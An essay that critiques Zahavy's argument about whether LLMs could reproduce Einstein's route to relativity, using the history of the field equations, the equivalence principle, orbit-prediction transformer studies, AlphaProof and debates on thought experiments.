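In his account of special relativity, Zahavy gives measurement a larger role than most historians do. He writes that Einstein resolved the contradictions of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which had "shattered" the assumption that light travels through a medium called the ether. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the travel times of light along two perpendicular paths and found no sign of the Earth's motion through the ether. But many physicists, including Michelson, still believed in the ether, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* points out. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shorten in the direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect.

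Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity doesn't name the Michelson-Morley experiment and refers only in passing to failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion relative to the "light medium". Gerald Holton argued in 1969 that the experiment's influence on Einstein was small and indirect. Einstein wrote in 1954 that he could not remember whether he had known of it at the time, but according to notes of a lecture he gave in Kyoto in 1922, he said he knew of Michelson's result as a student. Few historians now think the experiment prompted his work on relativity.

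Zahavy is also wrong to call the null result "exactly the second postulate". The second postulate says that the speed of light does not depend on the motion of its source. In 1908 Walther Ritz proposed a theory in which it does, and his theory predicts the same null result because the lamp and the mirrors move together.

Einstein's paper opens with a magnet and a coil of wire. Moving either one towards the other produces a current that depends only on their relative motion. Yet the accepted theory explained the two cases differently, with an electric field around the magnet only when the magnet moved. Both explanations predicted the right current, but Einstein objected to having two explanations for one phenomenon.

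This correction strengthens Zahavy's case that scientific revolutions can start even when the existing theory fits the data. It helps Schmidhuber's case at least as much, because a compressor should remove duplicated explanations.

### What Schmidhuber could reply

Zahavy's argument about missing gradients concerns only the second term of the formula, the corrections. A theory can also improve by getting shorter while its predictions stay the same. Lorentz's ether theory and special relativity agree on every experiment of the period, so L(D | T) is equal for both, but special relativity is shorter because it omits the ether and the separate hypothesis that objects contract. Minimum description length therefore favours special relativity without any error signal. Schmidhuber's definition allows for this, since he describes learning as searching for a program that reproduces the observations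 and is clearly shorter than the best one known.

He could say the same of gravity. Physics after 1905 needed one set of rules about space and time for electromagnetism and another for gravitation, and a unified theory needs only one set. Newton's theory also left a coincidence unexplained. The mass that resists acceleration and the mass that gravity pulls on are different quantities in the theory, but Loránd Eötvös had shown them to be equal to about one part in a billion. Their equality follows from the equivalence principle.

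However, this saves very few bits. Listing the two masses separately would take about 30 extra bits per body, but Newton's theory already avoided that with one line stating that they are equal. The only bits Einstein's theory saves are the ones in that line. Physicists regard this as one of the deepest unifications in their subject, yet it is worth about as many bits as Hall's exponent. Description length seems to track what physicists value quite well when there is a lot of data to compress, but rather badly when the improvement is understanding why a known rule holds.

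Zahavy anticipates the appeal to unity and answers that simplicity is usually visible only afterwards. General relativity is elegant, but Einstein went through abandoned tensors and wrong equations to reach it, and non-Euclidean geometry makes a theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. This is a good argument against any program that accepts only changes that bring immediate improvement. It is weaker against compression as a goal, because a program can search widely, keep long descriptions for a while and compare total lengths at the end, roughly as Einstein did.

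Schmidhuber acknowledges that his framework specifies what a creative system should aim for but not how to get there. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that generates given data. He also warns that ordinary statistical prediction misses some regularities. The digits of π look random to any program that predicts the next digit from the last few, although a very short program generates them all. He and Zahavy are closer on this point than the paper suggests. Both think that getting better at predicting the next item may never uncover the rule behind the sequence.

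### A model that learned orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility on planets. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, to predict where each planet would be next. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and was trained only on coordinates, with no text. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

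The team then checked whether the network had learned the law behind the orbits. They trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, reasoning that a network that already represented Newton's law would need few examples. They then ran symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's answers. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three did not include the distance.

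With a comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible. A planet's own mass leaves no trace in its orbit, since all bodies fall alike, so the network could not have inferred the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing the force at two moments in each test orbit, which left only the distance to account for. The strange formulas mean that the network's answers followed no single simple law and that the search fitted whatever it could to each sample, not that the network computes cosines of cosines.

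The team also tested three general-purpose models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models were given 450 positions and the force at ten of those positions, and were asked to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the team didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

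Zahavy cites the orbit experiment as evidence that inductive systems learn shortcuts even when data is plentiful. That is fair, but the experiment doesn't count against compression in Schmidhuber's sense. The network was trained to make accurate predictions, not to find a short description, so L(T) played no direct part in its training.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. The earlier experiment had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

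The network then learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it encoded the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described the orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better predictions, so selecting for accuracy alone would have favored it over the Newtonian one.

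The Newtonian result is less of a discovery than it sounds. For short time steps, a planet's next position is twice the present one, minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute something like the force to predict the next one. The researchers chose two because they knew that Newton's equation has this form. They also gave their simulated star the same mass every time, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied it, and two positions aren't enough to work out a star's mass. Researchers who knew what to look for could find the force in the network, but the network never output a law. The experiment does show that a small, well-chosen restriction can change what a network learns.

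In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a September 2026 article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) described an orbit experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, and dated it to July 2026. The description matches the 2025 paper, so 张 probably misdated that experiment rather than reporting a follow-up.

The article also reports that Mullainathan would judge AI systems on the simplicity of their theories and how much they explain, as well as on the accuracy of their predictions. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) proposes building a similar preference into the models themselves, by organising them around mechanisms that they can reuse from one problem to the next. Either proposal would restore the term that ordinary training leaves out. Weighing simplicity against scope would still require judgement, which would have been hard in 1914, when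 Nordström's theory was simpler and Einstein's was unfinished.

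## The gravitational field equations, 1912 to 1915: what deduction can do once the principles are given

Einstein's theory was unfinished in 1914 because he had the wrong field equations, the equations that determine how matter curves spacetime. Two years earlier he had written down equations very close to the right ones and rejected them. Zahavy treats the work from 1912 to 1915 as the deductive part, which an LLM could plausibly have done. Einstein's working notes survive, so we can check how much of the work was deduction.

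### From a principle to a metric

By the summer of 1912 Einstein had the equivalence principle and a theory of static gravitational fields, which don't change with time. In that theory, the speed of light at each place replaced Newton's gravitational potential. A thought experiment about a spinning disk then led him towards a new geometry. Norton, in *Einstein for Everyone*, explains it with one-foot rulers. On a disk ten feet across, ten rulers span the diameter and about 31 fit around the rim. If the disk is spinning, the rulers on the rim contract because they lie along the direction of motion. More than 31 now fit, so the circumference is more than π times the diameter, which violates Euclid's geometry. Since the spinning disk is accelerating and gravity resembles acceleration, gravity may also violate Euclid's geometry.

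In August Einstein moved to Zurich, where his former classmate Marcel Grossmann was a professor of mathematics. Grossmann searched the library and came back with Ricci and Levi-Civita's calculus for curved spaces. Its basic object is the metric g_μν, which converts differences in coordinates into distances and times:

ds² = g_μν dx^μ dx^ν

The indices μ and ν run over the four coordinates of spacetime, and the formula sums over all their combinations. Since g_μν equals g_νμ, the metric has ten independent components at each point. Einstein wanted these ten numbers to replace Newton's potential φ. He still needed a counterpart to Newton's equation ∇²φ = 4πGρ to determine the metric that a given distribution of matter produces.

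### Seven requirements

Zahavy lists seven things that Einstein required of the theory:

1. **Generalized relativity.** The laws hold in accelerated frames of reference as well as in uniformly moving ones.
2. **Equivalence.** Gravity and acceleration have the same local effects.
3. **Geodesics.** A freely falling body follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime.
4. **"Gravity gravitates."** All energy is a source of gravity, including the energy of the gravitational field itself, so the equations cannot be linear.
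5. **Stress-energy.** The source is the stress-energy tensor T_μν, a table of the density and flow of energy and momentum.
6. **A generalized Poisson equation.** The equation looks like Newton's, with a curvature tensor in place of ∇²φ and T_μν in place of the density ρ.
7. **The Newtonian limit.** For weak, static fields and slow bodies, the theory agrees with Newton's.

The list omits conservation of energy and momentum, which did more to determine the equations than anything on it. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, counts it among Einstein's main guiding principles. A careful solver could derive it, as Einstein did early in the notebook by treating a cloud of dust as many particles that each follow a geodesic.

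The list of premises that Zahavy would give an LLM also contains a good part of the answer, because the Poisson requirement already puts curvature on the left-hand side. Without that requirement, Einstein and Fokker's version of Nordström's theory comes close to meeting the rest. It works in any coordinates, its equation is nonlinear, bodies follow geodesics, and Straumann notes that it embodies the equivalence principle. It differs from general relativity in having one equation instead of ten.

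### The near miss

Norton has gone through the Zurich notebook page by page. The Riemann tensor, the full measure of curvature, appears at the top of one page with Grossmann's name beside it. Adding up some of its components gives the Ricci tensor R_μν, which has the ten components Einstein needed. The obvious equation was R_μν = κT_μν, where κ is a constant. But the Ricci tensor contains four terms with second derivatives of the metric, and only one has a counterpart in Newton's equation. Einstein wrote "should vanish" under the other three, and some pages later he got rid of them by restricting the choice of coordinates.

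Then he checked conservation. With his choice of coordinates, the weak-field equation conserved energy and momentum only if T, the trace of the stress-energy tensor, was the same everywhere. For ordinary matter T is essentially the density, so a star would have to be exactly as dense as the space around it. Einstein repaired the equation:

□(h_μν − ½η_μν h) = −2κT_μν

Here η_μν is the metric of flat spacetime, h_μν is the small departure from it, h is the trace of h_μν, and □ is ∇² with the time term that Nordström also used. As Straumann points out, this is the weak-field form of the final theory, and Einstein had it three years before he completed that theory.

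He gave it up because it makes space curve around the Sun. From his static theory he had kept the assumption that a static field changes only the time part of the metric and leaves space flat. The repaired equation gives instead

ds² = −(1 + 2φ/c²) c²dt² + (1 − 2φ/c²)(dx² + dy² + dz²)

and Einstein thought the last factor before the space terms had to be 1. For a planet moving at speed v, however, the effect of that factor is smaller than the effect of the time term by roughly v²/c², which for the Earth is one part in 100 million. The equation therefore does agree with Newton where it has to. Einstein had even warned in one of his 1912 papers that space might turn out not to be flat, and he knew that it wasn't on the spinning disk.

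He came close again with a piece of the Ricci tensor, which he dropped in Zurich but published as his new theory on 4 November 1915. Historians disagree about why he dropped it. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, argue that he mistook a convenient choice of coordinates for a permanent part of the theory, and the shortened equation then failed in rotating frames. Norton thinks Einstein knew he could choose coordinates freely but wrongly treated coordinate systems as physically real.

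### The Entwurf theory

With curvature apparently ruled out, Einstein started with a term of the Newtonian form and worked out what he had to add for energy and momentum to be conserved. He and Grossmann published the result in 1913 as the *Entwurf*, or draft, theory. Its ten complicated equations had no clear geometric meaning and held only in certain coordinate systems. Einstein and Grossmann believed that these were the only equations the method allowed, but Straumann notes that they weren't.

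In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used the theory to calculate the motion of Mercury's perihelion. Einstein's first answer was 1,821 arcseconds a century, more than three times the entire observed motion, and he wrote "independently checked" next to it. He had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, and because the formula squares that mass, his answer was a hundred times too large. The correct result is 18 arcseconds, while the motion that Newtonian theory couldn't explain was, by Einstein's figure, 45 arcseconds, give or take 5.

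Einstein didn't publish the 18 arcseconds or abandon the theory. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, call this perfectly rational, because a real prediction of 1,800 would have refuted the theory, while a shortfall was only disappointing. Einstein and Besso had looked for the rest in the Sun's rotation, but that effect was far too small and had the wrong sign. Two discoveries eventually undermined the theory. In September 1915 Einstein found that it did not treat rotation as he had thought, and in October he found that his later argument for its uniqueness was faulty.

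### Four papers in November 1915

Einstein then sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks.

- **4 November.** He returned to the piece of the Ricci tensor from the notebook. By analogy with electrostatics, he had previously defined the gravitational field as the gradient of the metric. He now used the Christoffel symbols, each a sum of three such gradients, and called his earlier choice "a fateful prejudice".
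- **11 November.** He extended the theory to all coordinate systems with R_μν = κT_μν. To do so he had to suppose that all matter is ultimately electromagnetic, which would make T zero.
- **18 November.** He derived Mercury's motion. Space around the Sun is empty, so the next correction did not affect this result.
- **25 November.** He dropped the supposition about matter and added a term containing T. In modern form the equations are

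R_μν − ½ R g_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

The left side contains the Ricci tensor R_μν, its trace R (a single number at each point that measures overall curvature) and the metric g_μν. On the right, T_μν is the stress-energy tensor, G is Newton's constant and c is the speed of light. The factor 8πG/c⁴, written κ in the earlier versions, is about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ in SI units, so it takes an enormous amount of energy to curve spacetime noticeably.

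The second term on the left guarantees conservation. For any metric, the divergence of R_μν is half the gradient of R, so subtracting ½Rg_μν leaves a quantity with zero divergence, and T_μν must then have zero divergence too. Without that term, R and T would have to be constant, which was the difficulty Einstein had met in 1912. He did not know the identity relating the divergence of R_μν to the gradient of R, and reached the same result by a longer calculation.

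### The Mercury calculation

The final theory gives a planet's path as an equation for u = 1/r, the inverse of its distance from the Sun, in terms of the angle θ it has travelled:

d²u/dθ² + u = GM/h² + 3GMu²/c²

M is the Sun's mass, and h here is the planet's angular momentum per unit of mass. Newton's theory gives the same equation without the last term, and its solution is an ellipse that closes exactly. The extra term is less than a ten-millionth of the total, but because of it the planet turns through slightly more than a full circle between one perihelion and the next. The excess per orbit, in radians, is

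Δθ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where a is half the long axis of the ellipse and e is its eccentricity. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 km. Mercury has a = 57.91 million km and e = 0.2056, so a(1 − e²) is 55.46 million km. That makes Δθ about 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415.2 orbits in a century, which brings the total to 43.0 arcseconds.

The Entwurf formula has 5π/2 in place of 6π, so it gives 5/12 of this, or 17.9. Einstein explained to Besso in January 1916 that the results differ because, in the new theory, the space parts of the metric vary enough to affect the orbit. His assumption that space was flat had therefore kept him from the right equations in 1912 and left most of Mercury's anomaly unexplained in 1913.

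This calculation is strictly deductive, and Zahavy is right that a machine could do it. Einstein finished it quickly because he had already done nearly the same calculation with Besso.

### AlphaProof and the Olympiad

Zahavy describes Einstein and Grossmann's work on the field equations as a search over geometric constraints. He thinks it closely mirrors what AI theorem provers do, and his main example is AlphaProof.

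AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A neural network proposes possible next steps, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and a search program explores the most promising branches, much as a chess program explores moves. The network learns by reinforcement. When a search ends in a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to propose the steps that led there. For practice problems, DeepMind used another model to translate about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. AlphaProof also trains while working on a hard problem. It generates many variations of the problem, learns to solve the easier ones and works towards the original.

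At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some solutions took days, though contestants have only nine hours. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini earned gold with 35 points, working in ordinary language within the time limit. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on that year's problems, AFP reported. AI systems have also proved theorems far beyond Olympiad level, so Zahavy's concession about deduction now looks cautious.

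Once someone has chosen the right premises, the derivation is short enough for a good physics student to do in an afternoon. Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, gives the modern version. If the left-hand side of the field equations depends only on the metric and its first two derivatives, and is linear in the second derivatives, it must be a combination of R_μν and Rg_μν, leaving aside the constant multiple of g_μν that Einstein added in 1917. Conservation fixes the ratio of their coefficients at −½, and agreement with Newton fixes the constant on the right-hand side.

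A prover might also have exposed the mistake of 1912. Grossmann stated in the 1913 paper that the Ricci tensor does not reduce to Newton's expression in weak static fields. Anyone trying to prove this in Lean would have found that they had to add an explicit premise that space is flat. Writing that assumption down would have made it much easier to question.

Zahavy suggested trying out subsets of the axioms. Seven requirements have only 128 subsets, so the search would be trivial. But the assumption that space is flat is not one of the seven, because Einstein had absorbed it into his idea of the Newtonian limit. A program would first have to split that requirement in two, so that it could discard "space is flat" while keeping the necessary part, "slow bodies move as Newton says".

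### Einstein had no theorem to prove

Zahavy adds that a theorem prover would still lack intent. It starts from a stated conjecture, whereas Einstein was trying to build a model of the world and nobody had told him what it should look like.

This contrast is weaker than it seems for the field equations. In each of the three problems it solved in 2024, AlphaProof had to find an answer, such as every real number with a certain property, before it could prove that the answer was correct. Looking for an equation that satisfies given requirements is a similar task. But an Olympiad problem comes with a complete and consistent set of conditions, whereas Einstein had to decide what the conditions were. The ones he had chosen by 1912, including flat space, ruled out the correct answer.

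The mathematician David Hilbert's work is the nearest thing to a historical test of what deduction can do once the principles are given. He heard Einstein lecture on the Entwurf theory in Göttingen in the summer of 1915 and presented his own field equations on 20 November. Janssen and Renn report that he had found the right starting point, the scalar curvature R, from which Einstein's equations follow. But the page proofs of his paper show that he had also accepted Einstein's mistaken argument that equations valid in all coordinates could not determine the metric. He therefore restricted the coordinates in the proofs, and removed the restriction before the paper was published. So a first-rate mathematician who was given the principles got most of the way in under five months, which supports Zahavy's concession.

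Intent matters more in deciding which evidence counts. Einstein wanted his theory to explain Mercury's orbit, yet in 1913 he accepted a version that explained only 18 arcseconds per century of the orbit's anomalous shift, less than half of the total. A proof checker could not have determined that this shortfall was tolerable but a failure to conserve momentum was not. In 1952 he told the physicist Max Born that the equations would be convincing even if no measurement had confirmed them, because they do away with the privileged frames of reference in earlier physics.

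### Which principle to give up

Einstein also changed his principles during the search, including the one that Zahavy treats as the product of the jump, whose history Norton traces. In early 1912, Einstein's equation for static fields implied that a group of masses fixed to a rigid frame could start moving with nothing pushing it, which violates the conservation of momentum. He tried two repairs that left the equation unchanged, but neither worked, so he added a term that turned out to be the energy of the gravitational field. The idea that "gravity gravitates" therefore entered his field equation to restore conservation of momentum, whereas Zahavy describes it as something Einstein deduced from E = mc² and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass.

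The repair weakened the equivalence principle. In a uniformly accelerating box, the speed of light increases in proportion to height, but the new equation allowed only fields in which the square root of that speed increases in proportion to height. The field inside the box was therefore no longer a gravitational field under the theory, and Einstein wrote that the principle seemed to hold only for "infinitely small fields". Under the Entwurf equations, it failed even for those fields. He published the equations anyway, and for two years he mostly avoided discussing the principle in detail. After November 1915, he restored it to its original role.

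A contradiction shows that at least one premise is false but not which one, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906. Einstein twice gave up his most famous idea to save conservation. He was right to trust conservation, but the final theory keeps both and gives up flat space instead. He could not have deduced from the contradiction alone that flat space was the false premise.

Einstein took the generalized principle of relativity to mean that all motion is relative, and he tried to achieve this with equations that hold in any coordinates. In 1917 Erich Kretschmann objected that this requirement excludes almost nothing, because a clever enough theorist can write nearly any theory that way. Janssen and Renn compare such rewriting to redrawing a map so that the shortest route between two cities becomes a straight line. The route looks different, but it was the shortest on the old map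 too. The finished theory still distinguishes free fall from other motion, so it does not satisfy the principle as Einstein first meant it.

This makes it hard for Zahavy to confine the jump to the first step. If choosing which principle to keep takes the same kind of insight as inventing one, then the years he assigns to deduction contain several jumps, and he credits LLMs with too much. If a program can make the choice by trying alternatives and comparing the results, as he suggests with his subsets of axioms, then machines can already revise the foundations of a theory, and only inventing a principle that nobody has stated remains out of reach. The notebook supports the second reading, at least for the revisions. Einstein made them in response to failed calculations, and the surviving pages give no sign that he imagined falling or accelerating to choose between them.

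Zahavy's concession also depends on starting from the assumptions of 1915, when Einstein had already found most of the errors in his 1912 assumptions. A harder test would supply the assumptions of August 1912, including flat space, and see whether the system could tell which one to reject. This would not be a valid test of an ordinary LLM, because it was trained on countless textbooks that contain the finished theory.

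## The falling observer and the elevator: does a new principle need physical simulation?

Einstein reached the equivalence principle in the autumn of 1907, nearly five years before he turned to curved geometry. He was writing a review of special relativity and could not fit gravity into the theory. By his own account, he realized that a person falling from the roof of a house feels no gravity. Any objects the person lets go of on the way down fall alongside and seem to float.

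Einstein did not write about this "happiest thought" until around 1920, in an article he never published. In 1922 he told an audience in Kyoto that it had come to him in his chair at the patent office. The 1907 review, which doesn't mention a falling man, compares a reference system that accelerates steadily through empty space with one at rest in a uniform gravitational field, and assumes the two are physically equivalent.

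The elevator came later still. In a popular book of 1917, Einstein described a man in a large chest in empty space, with some being pulling the chest upwards by a rope. The chest became an elevator in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), which he wrote with Leopold Infeld. Zahavy treats the falling man and the elevator as one act of imagination, but Einstein probably used the elevator to explain the principle to readers, so it is weak evidence of how he thought in 1907.

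Einstein's version of the principle also differed from the textbook one. Norton, in *What was Einstein's Principle of Equivalence*, follows Einstein's 1916 reply to the physicist Friedrich Kottler. In that reply, the principle covers only uniform acceleration and the uniform field it produces, but the region can be of any size. Textbooks usually say that free fall removes any gravitational field within a small enough region, and Wolfgang Pauli put it similarly in 1921. Einstein thought it absurd to suppose that a change of motion could remove the whole field around a star.

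Even in a small region, a real gravitational field leaves a trace. Gravity pulls slightly harder on the near side of a falling drop of liquid than on the far side, so the drop stretches. If we ignore surface tension, a smaller drop stretches in the same proportion. For a person falling feet first near the ground, the pull on head and feet differs by less than a millionth, which is too little to feel but which a sensitive enough instrument could detect.

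### What the principle predicts

The principle let Einstein answer questions about gravity by working them out for an accelerating chest, where he could use special relativity. Suppose a lamp on the floor shines at a detector on the ceiling, a height h above it. The light takes about h/c to arrive, and in that time a chest with acceleration g gains a speed of gh/c. The detector is therefore moving away from the light faster than the lamp was at the moment of emission, and the Doppler effect lowers the frequency by the fraction

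gh/c²

If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, the same must happen in a tower on Earth. No wave crests are lost on the way up, so the detector can count fewer per second only if clocks on the floor run slower than clocks on the ceiling. Over a height of 22.5 metres, the floor clock runs slower by a fraction of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, or roughly 80 billionths of a second a year. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured the effect over that height at Harvard in 1960, using gamma rays from iron, and their result matched the prediction to within about 10 per cent.

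Light must also bend. A beam that crosses the chest horizontally goes straight while the floor accelerates towards it, so someone inside sees the beam curve downwards. In a chest three metres wide, accelerating at g, it drops 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. Einstein looked for a measurable effect near the Sun, and in 1911 he calculated that starlight grazing it should bend by 0.83 arcseconds (his formula gives 0.87). Johann von Soldner had found nearly the same value in 1801 by treating light as a stream of Newtonian particles. The finished theory gives 1.75 arcseconds, twice what the 1911 formula gives.

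The general formula for the angle is

(1 + γ) × 2GM/(c²R)

where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius and γ measures how strongly the mass curves space, as distinct from time. The elevator argument supplies the 1 and leaves γ open. Einstein assumed until November 1915 that space around the Sun was flat, which makes γ zero. In general relativity it is 1. In Nordström's theory it is −1, so starlight does not bend at all, although that theory respects the equivalence principle as well. The principle gave Einstein real predictions eight years before he had the field equations, but it could not tell him which theory of gravity was right.

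### Zahavy's account of the thought

Zahavy divides the thought experiment into two stages. The physicist first imagines that released objects all hit the floor of the sealed elevator at the same time, then infers that acceleration and gravity are the same phenomenon. Zahavy compares the first stage to how AlphaProof invents variations of a problem to practise on, a method he had also used on a chess position that Penrose devised. But the rules of chess and mathematics determine in advance which variations are possible, while Einstein's thought experiment led to a new rule.

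Zahavy says a "physical prior" guided the inference. Einstein remembered what weight feels like, the imagined acceleration felt the same, and he concluded that the two were the same. No existing words described the idea, so language could not have led him to it. Zahavy calls this manipulative abduction, and thinks a system that only reads could not do it. Magnani uses the term more broadly, to include thinking by doing that doesn't require a sense of weight. In one of his standard examples, someone draws an extra line on a geometric diagram and notices a relation that was hard to see before.

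The imagined observation was also less new than Zahavy suggests. Newton proved in the *Principia* (1687) that bodies with the same acceleration in the same direction move relative to one another as if they were not accelerating. Anyone who knew this result could work out what a falling observer would see. Newton's physics also explains why objects released in the accelerating elevator appear to fall, since they keep their speed and the floor catches up with them. It does not explain why gravity should produce exactly the same result.

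Einstein's new steps were extending the equivalence from moving bodies to light, clocks and everything else, and treating the field in the elevator as real gravity. Both steps belong to the explanation, not to the imagined scene. But Zahavy thinks puzzles such as ARC-AGI already test explanation without bodily simulation. If so, he has placed the obstacle for machines in imagining the scene, which is the easier half of the thought experiment.

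A feeling could not have justified the conclusion either. Nobody can feel a difference of one part in a thousand in their own weight, and if lead and wood had fallen differently by that much, the principle would have been false. The evidence came from instruments, first Newton's pendulums and then Eötvös's far more precise balance. In Zahavy's favour, Einstein later recalled that he had been confident before he heard of Eötvös's results. He trusted a hunch beyond the evidence he knew of, though the hunch concerned an experimental law that every physicist had learned.

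Zahavy claims that general relativity needed abduction, that the abduction needed a felt simulation, and that no LLM can have a working equivalent. Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the next. According to *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, the critic Gangloff likewise denies that the jump is a single capacity and wants tests to separate the mechanisms.

### Did general relativity need abduction?

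Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, calls thought experiments ordinary arguments in picturesque form, with no special powers. Following him, we can write the elevator thought experiment as a four-line argument.

1. In a uniform gravitational field, all bodies fall with the same acceleration.
2. In an accelerating elevator far from any gravity, all released bodies approach the floor with the same acceleration.
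3. So no experiment with falling bodies can tell the two situations apart.
4. So no experiment of any kind can.

Line 3 follows by deduction. Line 4 generalises from mechanics to all of physics, and it could have been false, since light might have behaved differently. Einstein's wording in 1916 is consistent with a generalisation. He wrote that, as far as we know the laws of nature, nothing prevents us from treating the accelerated system as at rest.

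On Norton's account, then, the argument needs only deduction and induction. On Peirce's, line 4 is an abduction, because the principle would explain why all bodies fall alike. Either label is defensible, but the choice affects Zahavy's case because he says LLMs have already mastered induction.

Norton thinks thought experiments involve nothing more than argument, because they can teach us about the world only by drawing on what we already know of it. He has found none in science whose result we couldn't reach by arguing from the same knowledge. He compares believers in a special faculty to people who credit an oracle with mysterious powers when it only tells them what they could have inferred themselves.

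This explains what supports the conclusion, but not why Einstein put these premises together when other physicists, who knew them all, had not. Norton nearly concedes this when he discusses arguments that end in a contradiction. He agrees with the philosopher Tamar Gendler that such an argument does not settle which assumption to drop, and he thinks the scientist's leanings and wider interests largely decide it. Zahavy can therefore give up the word "abduction" and still ask where those leanings come from.

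### Did Einstein have to feel it?

The best evidence that Einstein thought with his body is his letter to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who was asking mathematicians how they worked and published the reply in 1945. Einstein wrote that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. He used signs and more or less clear images that he could reproduce and combine at will. Most were visual and some were muscular, and he searched for words only afterwards, with effort. Zahavy quotes the remark about words but omits the one about muscles, which would have supported his argument better.

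Einstein was describing his thinking in general, almost forty years after his time at the patent office, and the letter doesn't mention gravity. He called combining these elements the essential feature of productive thought. That is in tension with Zahavy's complaint that the AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana, only recombines existing concepts. Not everyone thinks as Einstein did. The mathematician George Pólya told Hadamard that a decisive idea often came to him with a well-chosen word.

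The philosopher Nancy Nersessian offers a more general reason why imagining might matter. She holds that a thought experimenter builds a mental model of a situation and draws conclusions by manipulating it, without first stating premises. For example, someone who pictures four objects at the corners of a square can see which are diagonally opposite without using a rule of geometry. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* similarly recommends that empiricists evaluate thought experiments more like laboratory experiments than like arguments. On either view, Einstein may have learned something by imagining the scene that he would not have found by reasoning from stated premises.

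Norton's answer includes a case where the picture misleads. A rod cut from a metal plate exactly fits the slot it leaves. The rod is then sent back towards the slot at high speed and at a slant, with the two kept parallel. In the plate's frame, the moving rod has shrunk and passes through easily. In the rod's frame, the slot has shrunk, so it seems the rod should not fit. Because both cannot be right, it is natural to conclude, wrongly, that moving objects do not really contract.

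The mistake is to assume that the rod and slot are parallel from both points of view. The equations of special relativity show that from the rod's point of view they are tilted relative to each other, which lets the rod through. Calculation therefore exposed an error that came from imagining the scene. Nersessian could reply that the corrected picture is also a mental model, but the equations were needed to correct it.

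A mental model does not have to be bodily. Farmer draws on Nersessian's work on James Clerk Maxwell, who developed his theory of electromagnetism using an imaginary system of vortices. He suggests that this kind of reasoning depends on the representation, and that whoever manipulates it does not need a body. A change of diagram or notation can make a relation easy to find, as a contour map shows the shape of a hill to someone who has never climbed it. Farmer admits that the historical cases fit his reading and the bodily one equally well.

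He is most interested in what he calls identity abduction, the proposal that two separately developed structures are the same thing. To count, the proposal must not come from the prompt, must state exactly what corresponds to what, and must have a consequence that can be checked afterwards. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) suggests that the equivalence principle may be an example, because it identifies inertial with gravitational mass. It fits the conditions quite well, since Einstein matched acceleration with a gravitational field, and others could check the consequence that clocks slow down.

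Farmer also reports an example from an AI. On 10 July 2026 he gave Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that accepts images, a diagram of a theory about the permanent distortion that gravitational waves leave behind. He asked it to search the web for similar-looking images and see whether their sources could improve the theory. The model noticed that the diagram's sphere is marked with short lines whose two ends look alike, as in maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter in between. It proposed that the mathematics in the diagram is equivalent to a standard method for turning those distortions into maps of mass.

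The proposal passed some checks. At angular scale ℓ (larger ℓ means finer detail), both operations depend on (ℓ−1)ℓ(ℓ+1)(ℓ+2), apart from a constant factor, and both lose the patterns with ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1. But Farmer chose the search strategy, the checks took place in the same session, and he doesn't claim that the connection is new. He also excludes causal and mechanistic hypotheses from his account. If the example counts as an abduction, it is evidence against the idea that every abduction needs a body, but matching two existing pieces of mathematics is much less than proposing a law of nature.

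### Could an LLM have a working equivalent?

Zahavy calls LLMs "Chinese Rooms" and cites Stevan Harnad, but the philosopher John Searle introduced the idea in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of it, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

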